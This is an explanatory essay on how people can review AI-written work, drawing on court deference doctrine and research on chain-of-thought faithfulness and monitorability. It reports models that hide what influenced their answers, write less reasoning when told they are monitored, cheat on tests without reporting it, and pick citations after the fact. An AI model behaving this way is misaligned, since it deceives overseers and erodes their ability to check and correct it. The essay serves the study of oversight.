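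Comparing the agent's work with the patient's full record worked much better. Ghafouri combined the AI reviewers with a program that applied fixed rules to the record, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. The test's automatic grader had checked only the results, and it had accepted all 38 cases in which an agent skipped a required laboratory check. To catch these errors, a reviewer therefore had to look beyond the results and check what the agent had done, rather than read its explanation of why.

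Scientific papers are harder to check, since no fixed rules can determine whether a conclusion follows from an experiment. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI peer reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in its review 27% of the time. Reviewers often overlooked numbers that didn't match or conclusions that reversed cause and effect. Sometimes a system noticed the error while reading but left it out of its review. The systems in this comparison ran on open models, and stronger models may find more errors.

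Subject knowledge seems to matter for AI reviewers as it does for people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A specialised reviewing system was better than any single model at finding bad citations in the astrophysics papers. It had no clear advantage in the machine learning papers, apparently because the single models had more knowledge of that literature.

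Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers or errors planted by the researchers, who otherwise couldn't have scored the reviewers. Errors in expert work are often less definite. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators not to count a plausible claim as an error merely because the solution failed to justify it. The hospital memo's assumption about younger patients is such a claim. It may be true, and a reviewer following those rules might have passed it, even though it accounts for 60 of the 80 avoided admissions projected in the memo.

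## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

The hospital can act on a sound calculation of 20 avoided admissions even if the model copied the number from a consultant's estimate and wrote the calculation to fit. The number's source matters more if the hospital wants to rely on the next memo with less checking. From this memo, a manager might conclude that the model leaves out patients whom a trial didn't cover, when the next memo will be only as good as the next consultant's estimate.

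The hidden influence could also be something the hospital would object to. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. It found details about applicants that significantly changed a model's decisions but that the model's reasoning didn't mention. Each rejection could still come with a respectable argument, so someone who judged the arguments one at a time might never notice the bias.

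### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for hidden influences on a model's answer by planting one. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some of their hints attributed an answer to an authority, and others put the right answers to the example questions in a consistent position. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned the hints.

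In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length isn't a sign of openness. Training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

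Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

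Young also scored the same cases a second way, by searching the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sending the cases without a match to three other AI judges:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and other judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
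| The question's data lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the hint that cites a professor's opinion. A model might note that a professor favours B, then claim to reach B by its own analysis. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. No person labelled the cases, so the results can't show which method was more accurate. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference, but the judging had also changed, and perhaps the model had too.

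Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times, 20 of them by chance. In those 20 cases, it would be false for the reasoning to credit the hint, but the test would count not crediting it as a failure. Young used settings that reduce this randomness, but asked each question only once without a hint.

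All these rates concern the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a hospital may receive only the finished memo. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in another 11.8%.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) collected answers in which models had used a plainly illogical step and presented it as sound. They then asked the models to check their answers in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in all 13 of its answers that people had confirmed as faulty, which the researchers took as a sign that it knew the steps were illogical. But it also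 flagged 40 answers without a confirmed error, out of 69 in total, so the result may partly reflect a tendency to report errors too readily.

### Changing the written steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues kept the question the same but changed a Claude model's reasoning. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. In the hospital memo, a researcher could change the 500 older patients to 600 and let the model continue. If the answer comes from the written calculation, the model should now predict 24 avoided admissions (600 × 4%). If it still predicts 20, the number probably came from somewhere else, although the model might also have corrected for the planted mistake.

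On some tasks the models relied heavily on their written reasoning, while on others they seemed to write it after reaching an answer.

More recently, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied when models settle on an answer by interrupting them partway through their reasoning and making them answer at once. It also used *probes*, small programs trained to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. On MMLU, a set of fairly easy exam questions, both methods predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, well before an AI monitor could identify it from the text. On harder, graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually, which suggests that the written steps helped the model reach its answer.

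But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the probe may be detecting what the model is about to write instead of its final answer. Interrupting the model to get an early answer avoids this problem, but the model might have given a different answer if allowed to continue.

### Models that need fewer written steps

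If models rely on their written reasoning mainly for hard problems, that reasoning will reveal less as fewer problems are hard for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring this in new models before companies release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

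In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a wider range of tasks, separately puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

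The hospital memo's calculation takes a person less than a minute. A model like Astra could work out the 20 without writing anything down, so the written calculation might be an accurate record of how the answer was reached, or only a presentable way to justify it.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated such poor control as a safeguard. The models in AISI's tests were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

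OpenAI has reached similar conclusions about its own models. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as models become more intelligent. It reports that models with better basic training can solve more without written steps, and that some later training can give models more control over what they write.

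Even so, a monitor doesn't need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. One sentence about copying the consultant's figure would be enough to alert the hospital. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says reading a model's reasoning may be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out.

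Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably report it when asked. Training a model against a monitor can also make its written reasoning less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls written reasoning a fragile source of oversight and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

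### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests are becoming less useful for the best models, which seldom fall for the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question.

For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second AI model sees the first model's answer and the description of another patient, who differs in one or two respects, and predicts what the first model will conclude. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score is

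(0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped somewhat. The scores can't reach 100%, because models sometimes answer inconsistently. The researchers estimated the highest possible score for two models, at 78% and 91%, which is more than twice what the explanations achieved.

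Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced the model's explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings, which seems fair, though the difference is small. A sensible argument for an answer is a moderately good guide to what a model will do next, even when a different model wrote it.

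Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle reasonably supported the first choice, so a reader who checked only that choice would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

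### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model knows from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this down, and then looks through its documents for one that agrees. The citation passes a support check, but the document played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. Some systems fail this test by design because they write the whole answer before searching for sources.

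Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered a question using five passages and cited the ones behind each statement.
2. The researchers copied a few words of a statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that statement.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

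The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had previously judged that passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated document. The model seems to have often chosen citations by matching words.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. This happened with about 14% of cited statements on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third and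 3% on questions based on other web pages. The lower rates may reflect the different model or stricter scoring.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. None chose its citations more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have missed an improvement of less than seven percentage points. But there was little reason to expect an improvement, since a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites.

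Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions. It was told to answer from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words once the researchers had planted them. They didn't check individual cases to find out whether this was the explanation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can settle such questions from a model's inputs and outputs, because the model can write identical text whether it used the document or its memory. The paper instead intervenes on the model's internal activity to find which parts affect its citations.

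For a single factual claim, the order may not matter much. Berlin is the capital whichever document the model read first. The order is more important when the evidence is mixed. Suppose 20 trials have tested a drug that doesn't work, and each had a 5% chance of finding a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one did is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a model concludes that the drug works and then looks for a trial to cite, it will therefore find one about two times in three. The trial will be real and will support the sentence, but the citation won't show the reader that the model reached its conclusion without first weighing the evidence.

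### Judges also write their reasons afterwards

People often decide first and explain later. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and work out the justification while writing the notes. A judge may know which side should win before drafting the opinion. If we accept their reasons, it may seem unfair to reject an AI's reasons because it wrote them after choosing the answer.

Written reasons are useful even if they don't describe how the writer decided, because other people can test them. The losing side can compare a judge's opinion with the evidence and the law, and an appellate court can reverse the ruling if the reasons are unsound. Writing can also improve the decision, since a judge who can't write a convincing argument for a ruling may reconsider it. In *Salve Regina*, the trial judge's "feel" for state law may well have been the real basis for his ruling, but the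 Supreme Court wanted an analysis that other judges could examine. Under *Chenery*, courts likewise judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, without asking what its officials privately thought.

The clinical rubric by Jiang and colleagues also scores only the written argument, which may be all a doctor needs when deciding how to treat one patient.

The comparison with judges works less well when a reader uses one good argument to predict the next. Suppose the model always copies the consultant's estimate and then writes a calculation to fit, and consultants are right 90% of the time. The chance that ten memos in a row have the right figure is

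0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So more than a third of the time, the hospital would see ten correct figures with ten sound calculations, just as it would from a model that really did the work. If it then stopped checking, about one in ten later memos would be wrong. Reading the ten calculations more carefully wouldn't help, because they contain no errors.

A judge's published reasons also constrain later decisions somewhat, because a lawyer with a similar case can quote the earlier opinion and ask for the same treatment. GPT-5.2 had no such constraint when it dropped its principle about active measures, because the second question included nothing from the first. Likewise, if a hospital requested each memo in a separate session, its earlier memos would not constrain a new one unless the hospital supplied them.

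The hospital also can't simply ask the model what influenced it. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own answers. The hospital would learn more by sending the same request twice, changing only the number of avoided admissions the consultant expects, from 20 to 35. If the memo's figure changes with the consultant's, the calculation didn't determine it. This test takes only a few minutes, but someone first has to suspect that the consultant's estimate influenced the memo.

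## Do the courts' reasons for deferring apply to AI?

An appellate judge who defers to a trial judge knows a good deal about how that judge worked, because the trial was public, there is a transcript, and the losing side has every reason to point out mistakes. A hospital that receives a memo from an AI model usually knows only what it asked for and what came back. The hospital might still be right to defer on some questions, but only where the courts' reasons for deferring also apply to the model.

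### Who has seen more

Appellate courts defer to the trial judge on facts partly because the judge heard the witnesses and they did not. This reason mostly doesn't apply when an AI works from documents that anyone can open, because the reviewer can read the same pages the model read.

The courts' reason for deferring does apply when the AI has information that the reviewer lacks. An AI agent might run 400 laboratory experiments overnight and report that one sample was contaminated, or search patient files that the reviewer isn't allowed to open. *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) distinguishes "global" facts, which everyone knows, from "local" facts, which only the trial court or agency knows. In the paper's model, an appellate court can rationally let a decision stand even if it has strong reason to think the decision is wrong.

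Local facts are often easier to share when an AI collects them. A trial judge can't hand over an impression of a nervous witness, but a laboratory can save every instrument reading and every file its agent opened. A reviewer can use those logs to check the contaminated sample, so the laboratory can remove this reason for deferring by keeping them.

The courts' other reasons for deferring on facts only partly apply to AI. Courts presume that trial judges are experienced because of their position, but an AI's skill at a task needs testing. The effort of repeating the work matters to a reviewer with little time, although a second AI model can do it cheaply (and may repeat the mistakes). Concern about burdening the parties hardly applies, since a model can redo a memo in minutes.

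Standards of review also protect the role the law gives each institution. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, courts used to defer to agencies' readings of statutes because agencies had discretion to make policy and couldn't use it effectively if judges second-guessed every interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024. A hospital's AI model has no comparable authority, so a reviewer who overrules it isn't taking over a decision that belongs to someone else.

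### Reviewers who know less than the AI

Appellate courts are well placed to decide questions of law afresh, but a manager reviewing a model's medical memo may have neither the time nor the knowledge to reassess its inferences. If only competence mattered, a manager who is right less often than the model should defer to it on inferences too.

Oldfather, in *Universal De Novo Review*, doubts that superior competence fully explains fresh review of legal questions, even in courts. Appellate judges are unlikely to be better placed than trial judges to answer every legal question, and growing caseloads have left them less time for each one. Another common justification is the need for uniform law. Oldfather thinks no single reason justifies fresh review of every legal question, though several together might justify it as a general rule.

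Fresh review can also produce bad law. An appellate court that decides a legal question usually makes law for later cases, and it may do so badly if the facts are unusual, the lawyers argue poorly or the judges lack the necessary expertise. Oldfather suggests allowing some deference on new legal questions when the appellate court has reason to think it is badly placed to make a rule.

A hospital reviewer who rejects the figure of 80 could make the same mistake by writing a rule that no memo may apply a trial's result to patients of other ages. Like the scope check modelled on cassation, this rule would block sound extrapolations as well as unsound ones. A reviewer without medical training would do better to send the memo back for evidence and leave the general rule to a specialist.

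The need for uniformity is probably stronger for AI than for courts. Trial judges tend to make different mistakes, whereas one model can make the same mistake for everyone who uses it. If 1,000 hospitals each request 50 memos a year from the same model, and 2% of the memos apply a trial to patients of the wrong age, that one flaw produces 1,000 faulty memos a year. Someone has to decide afresh how memos should account for age when applying a trial, even if no hospital's reviewer is qualified to do it.

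### Findings shaped to survive review

A trial judge who expects deference on facts can use it to get around an appellate court's view of the law. Shahshahani, in *The Fact-Law Distinction*, analyses this with a formal model of two courts that disagree about the law. Each court wants what it considers the right result in the present case and a good rule for later ones. In the paper's example, the trial court thinks the speed limit should be 60 mph, the appellate court thinks it should be 50, and a driver was doing 52. The game has three moves:

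1. Chance determines the driver's true speed and what the paper record shows, which may be slightly wrong. The trial court learns the true speed. The appellate court sees only the record, but knows how far off it could be.
2. The trial court reports a speed. It can depart from the record, at some cost, provided the reported speed is one that the record leaves possible. The appellate court must accept any finding in that range, because it isn't clearly wrong.
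3. The appellate court sets the speed limit. The limit decides this case, using the reported speed, and also governs later drivers.

The trial court can't acquit the driver by announcing a limit of 60, because the appellate court decides the law for itself. But it can find that the driver was doing 48. The appellate court could respond by lowering the limit to just below 48, but that would give it a bad rule for everyone else. Shahshahani proves that the game has no equilibrium in which the trial court always reports truthfully. (In an equilibrium, neither court could do better by changing only its own strategy.)

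This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the appellate court would decide. Suppose the record may be wrong by up to 5 mph either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The appellate court gains 5 points for the right result in this case and loses one point for each mph between the limit and its ideal of 50. The trial court would acquit anyone driving below 60, so it reports the lowest speed it can.

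| Speed in the record | Lowest speed the trial court can report | Chance the driver exceeded 50 | Value of keeping the limit at 50 | Value of lowering it enough to convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 47 | 70% | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5 |
| 54 | 49 | 90% | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5 |

If the record shows 52, the appellate court lets the acquittal stand, although it thinks the driver was probably speeding. If the record shows 54, it would lower the limit. The trial court expects this and doesn't report a false speed, so the limit stays at 50 in both cases. An outsider would see an appellate court that always applies the same rule, but not the threat that deters the trial court from misreporting.

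The trial court's freedom can also help both courts. If the record shows a speed of 52 but the trial court has learned that the driver was doing 48, reporting the true speed gives both courts the result they want. In Shahshahani's model, deference always benefits the trial court but benefits the appellate court only when the two courts' views of the law are close.

Shahshahani gives a possible example from the 1960s. After the Supreme Court barred illegally seized evidence from state criminal trials, police in some states began to testify that suspects had panicked and dropped the evidence on the ground. Some trial judges may have believed this testimony too readily because they disliked the new rule. Shahshahani's model explains why judges could do this unchecked, but it doesn't estimate how many did.

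Something similar could happen with a language model, even if it has no opinion about the law. Suppose a developer trains a model on reviewers' approvals, and the reviewers examine inferences closely but approve findings of fact with little checking. Training would then reward memos that present inferences as findings. The hospital memo might say that the hospital "has 2,000 eligible patients", which looks like a count from the records but depends on the assumption about younger patients. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason not to announce that one type of claim will always be checked lightly.

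Checking the sources reduces the problem. If the record in the speeding case were accurate to within 1 mph, a trial court couldn't treat a recorded speed of 52 mph as anything below 51. Similarly, a reviewer who looks up the patients' ages can usually tell if the model has misstated them.

### When a light check looks like an endorsement

Under deferential review, a court may uphold a decision it would not have made itself. Later readers can easily forget this. Masur and Ouellette collect examples from several areas of law in *Deference Mistakes*.

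In one case, a federal appeals court reviewed a state prisoner's claim that he had a right to see a witness's psychiatric records. In such cases, the court decides only whether existing law clearly established the right, and it found that the law had not. A later court cited the decision as holding that refusing access to the records did not violate the Constitution.

A similar problem arises with patents. Someone who challenges a patent in an infringement lawsuit needs clear and convincing evidence that it is invalid. An applicant for a new patent gets no such protection. Even so, the US patent office has granted new patents based on court decisions that merely let existing ones stand.

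Mistakes may cancel out if they go in both directions, but they can shift the law if most go the same way. Defendants bring almost all criminal appeals, for example, so appellate courts mostly see rulings that admitted the prosecution's evidence. They uphold many of these as reasonable. If later judges take this to mean that similar evidence *should* come in, courts will gradually admit more of it. Masur and Ouellette claim to have proved only that the conditions for this exist, not that it has happened.

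An organisation can create the same problem by giving a model its approved memos as examples. Suppose reviewers accept any estimate up to 10% above the last approved one, and each new memo uses the full margin. An estimate of 20 avoided admissions would nearly double after seven memos, without any new evidence:

20 × 1.1⁷ ≈ 39

Masur and Ouellette consider asking courts to say when they might have decided differently without deferring. A hospital could do something similar by recording what the reviewer checked. The reviewer might write that they compared the trial's figures with the report, but accepted the estimate for younger patients as reasonable without recalculating it. Tian and Narayanan's grades for AI-assisted proofs serve the same purpose. The note would need to stay attached to the memo, because a later reader who sees only "approved" is likely to assume the reviewer checked more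 than they did.

### How courts treat decisions made with AI

Schlegel, a Louisiana appellate judge, argues for less deference when a trial court has used generative AI in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*. He would consider extending de novo review to findings of fact and rulings on evidence. He argues that a human judge can explain how they weighed the evidence, but an appellate court can't see how an AI weighed it or examine the training data for bias. "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" he asks. He concedes that de novo review would add to appellate courts' work and could slow cases down.

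Fresh review has the advantage that the appellate judges don't need to understand the AI. But if the finding depends on a witness's honesty, their reading of a transcript would replace the judgment of someone who heard the witness and had some help from an AI. It might be better to return the case and ask the trial judge to decide the point again without the AI.

Changing the standard of review may also have less effect than Schlegel expects. Stiglitz (2026) found no consistent association between the deference regime courts applied to agencies and how often the agencies won. The standards may still have an effect, since agencies that expect deference might make bolder decisions and so lose just as often.

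Schlegel's proposal also depends on the appellate court knowing that someone used AI. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court learned the details of the AI use only after it ordered the government to produce more documents. The case concerned more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, that the US government cancelled in April 2025. Judge McMahon held in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

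Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, chose which grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters and didn't define DEI. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and a series of talks about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war. The grants and their descriptions were real, and the weak step was the inference from the description to the label, so checking the sources would have found little wrong.

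These weak inferences weren't hard to spot. When lawyers showed the endowment's acting chairman some of ChatGPT's explanations, he agreed that they didn't show a connection to DEI. Before the cancellations, he had asked Fox to spare any grant whose explanation made clear that it had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

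The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to produce the missing material, it handed over about 3,700 more, and the ChatGPT prompts and answers became evidence. McMahon wrote that without them the court couldn't tell whether the government's stated reasons were its real ones. The letters to grant holders had mentioned the agency's needs and the president's agenda, but not ChatGPT or DEI.

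The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because the government had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She based her decision on free speech, equal protection and the department's lack of legal authority to cancel the grants. She didn't decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally governs how courts review agencies' reasoning. The case therefore doesn't settle how much courts should defer to an agency that uses AI lawfully. When the decision came out in May, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

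Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's commentary on the case, advises companies to assume that their prompts and AI outputs may become evidence. It also warns that a superficial human review may give them little protection. The case gives reviewers a practical reason to ask for the prompt as well as the answers. The wording "relate at all" invites a yes for almost anything, and a reader who saw only the answers wouldn't know the question was worded that way. In the hospital's case, the prompt would show that the model had seen the consultant's estimate.

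*Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, by Orbea and Froude of the legal organisation Democracy Forward, proposes that courts scrutinise an agency's use of AI more closely when Congress gave the agency broad discretion, when the AI produced substantive analysis or drafted a rule, or when people's rights or safety are at stake. Courts would be less demanding when experts use AI to find facts along with their sources or to summarise documents.

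This resembles the appellate approach, but it bases scrutiny on what the AI did and how much harm a mistake could cause. Checking summaries less closely seems risky because AI summaries often leave out the limits on a study's findings. The risk is smaller if the experts open the original documents, and Orbea and Froude assume that people can check and control this kind of work.

### Deferring to a tested system

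*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that courts defer to audited AI systems. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and a new procedure would be required if an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so reviewing every decision separately could take a lot of work. One audit can cover many decisions. For example, a 200-hour audit that covers 10,000 memos averages 72 seconds per memo.

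Rules about updates matter because newer models can be worse at some tasks. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's default model produced more false citations in late 2025 than in mid-2024. A hospital that relied on an audit of the earlier version would have missed the increase.

How much an audit can establish depends on how well the auditor recognises errors. If a model makes a serious error in 5% of its memos, the chance that 59 randomly chosen memos contain none is

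0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

An auditor who checks 59 memos and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. But this assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 40% of faulty inferences, the same result rules out only error rates above about 12.5%, because 40% of 12.5% is 5%. To rule out a rate of 5%, the auditor would need to check 149 memos and find no errors. Checking more memos will not reveal a kind of error that the auditor never notices.

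An audit can still use scarce expertise better than routine review does. The hospital could pay specialists to examine a sample closely, and could choose old questions whose answers are now known. The results would give it some evidence about whether to trust the model's inferences on similar questions. A manager reading one memo at a time can't provide that evidence.

### How to spend three hours

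An invented memo shows how a reviewer might divide their time. It cites ten sources and draws one main inference from them:

| | Each source | The inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | 15% |
| Time to check | 0.1 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 95% | 40% |

Checking all ten sources takes one hour and finds 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475 errors on average. Checking the inference takes two hours and finds 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 errors on average, or 0.03 per hour. Source checks find about 16 times as many errors per hour, so they should normally come first.

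But the inference is the bigger risk once the reviewer has done both. Assume that errors occur independently and that the reviewer's chance of catching one doesn't depend on the others. The chance that at least one source error remains is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%

The chance that the inference is still wrong is 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. Combining the two gives the following results:

| Checks | Hours | Chance that at least one error remains |
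|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.1% |
| Inference only | 2 | 45.5% |
| Sources only | 1 | 17.1% |
| Both | 3 | 11.2% |

Real errors may not be independent. If all the source errors come from one faulty database, they will tend to occur together, and finding one should lead the reviewer to the rest. A persuasive error may also fool both the model that wrote the memo and the model that reviews it, which would make 40% too optimistic. The result depends heavily on this rate:

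| Faulty inferences caught | Errors found per hour | Chance the inference is still wrong | Chance that any error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.015 | 12% | 14.2% |
| 40% | 0.030 | 9% | 11.2% |
| 60% | 0.045 | 6% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 0.060 | 3% | 5.4% |

Even if the reviewer caught 80% of faulty inferences, checking sources would find far more errors per hour. The reviewer would have to catch about 84% to reduce the risk of a remaining faulty inference to 2.5%, the same as the risk of a remaining source error. If an AI checked the sources and caught only 75% of the errors, the risk of a remaining source error would rise to 11.8%, which is more than the 9% risk from the inference.

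A reviewer who has finished checking the sources could check them again. If the reviewer caught 95% of the remaining errors, the second pass would yield 0.024 errors per hour, slightly fewer than the 0.03 from checking the inference. If the reviewer caught less than about 32% of the errors in the inference, checking it would yield fewer errors per hour than the second pass. In practice, the reviewer would probably catch less than 95% on the second pass, because errors missed the first time tend to be harder to see.

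Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, but a wrong page number may do no harm, while a faulty inference may lead a hospital to buy the wrong drug. If a faulty inference does more than about 16 times as much harm as a source error, an hour spent checking the inference prevents more harm than an hour spent checking sources. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The inference is sound 85% of the time, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects more than about 7% of sound inferences will reject more sound inferences than faulty ones. This supports the courts' requirement of a firm conviction before overturning a finding, at least for reviewers who aren't very good at judging inferences.

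The calculation also supports the courts' practice of deciding general questions afresh. If correcting an inference once corrects every memo that uses it, a two-hour check finds 0.03 errors per hour for each of those memos. With more than about 16 such memos, the reviewer should check the inference before the sources. Paying for several reviewers, as appellate courts do, would also be worthwhile. Three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of faulty inferences would together catch 78% (1 − 0.6³), though they would also raise more false alarms.

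For 50 memos, both checks take 150 hours. If the reviewer has only 100 hours, the source checks take 50 and leave time for 25 inference checks. The reviewer could try to fit in all 50 inference checks by spending one hour on each instead of two, but rushed reviews tend to be more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

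Sorting the questions also takes time. *Flow-by-Flow* treats deciding whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion as a separate part of a reviewer's work. If this took 15 minutes per memo, it would use 12.5 of the reviewer's 100 hours, enough for six inference checks. A reviewer could save most of that time by skipping the legal categories and looking only for inferences that recur. In the hospital's memos, the reviewer could start with an obvious one, applying a trial's result to patients of other ages.
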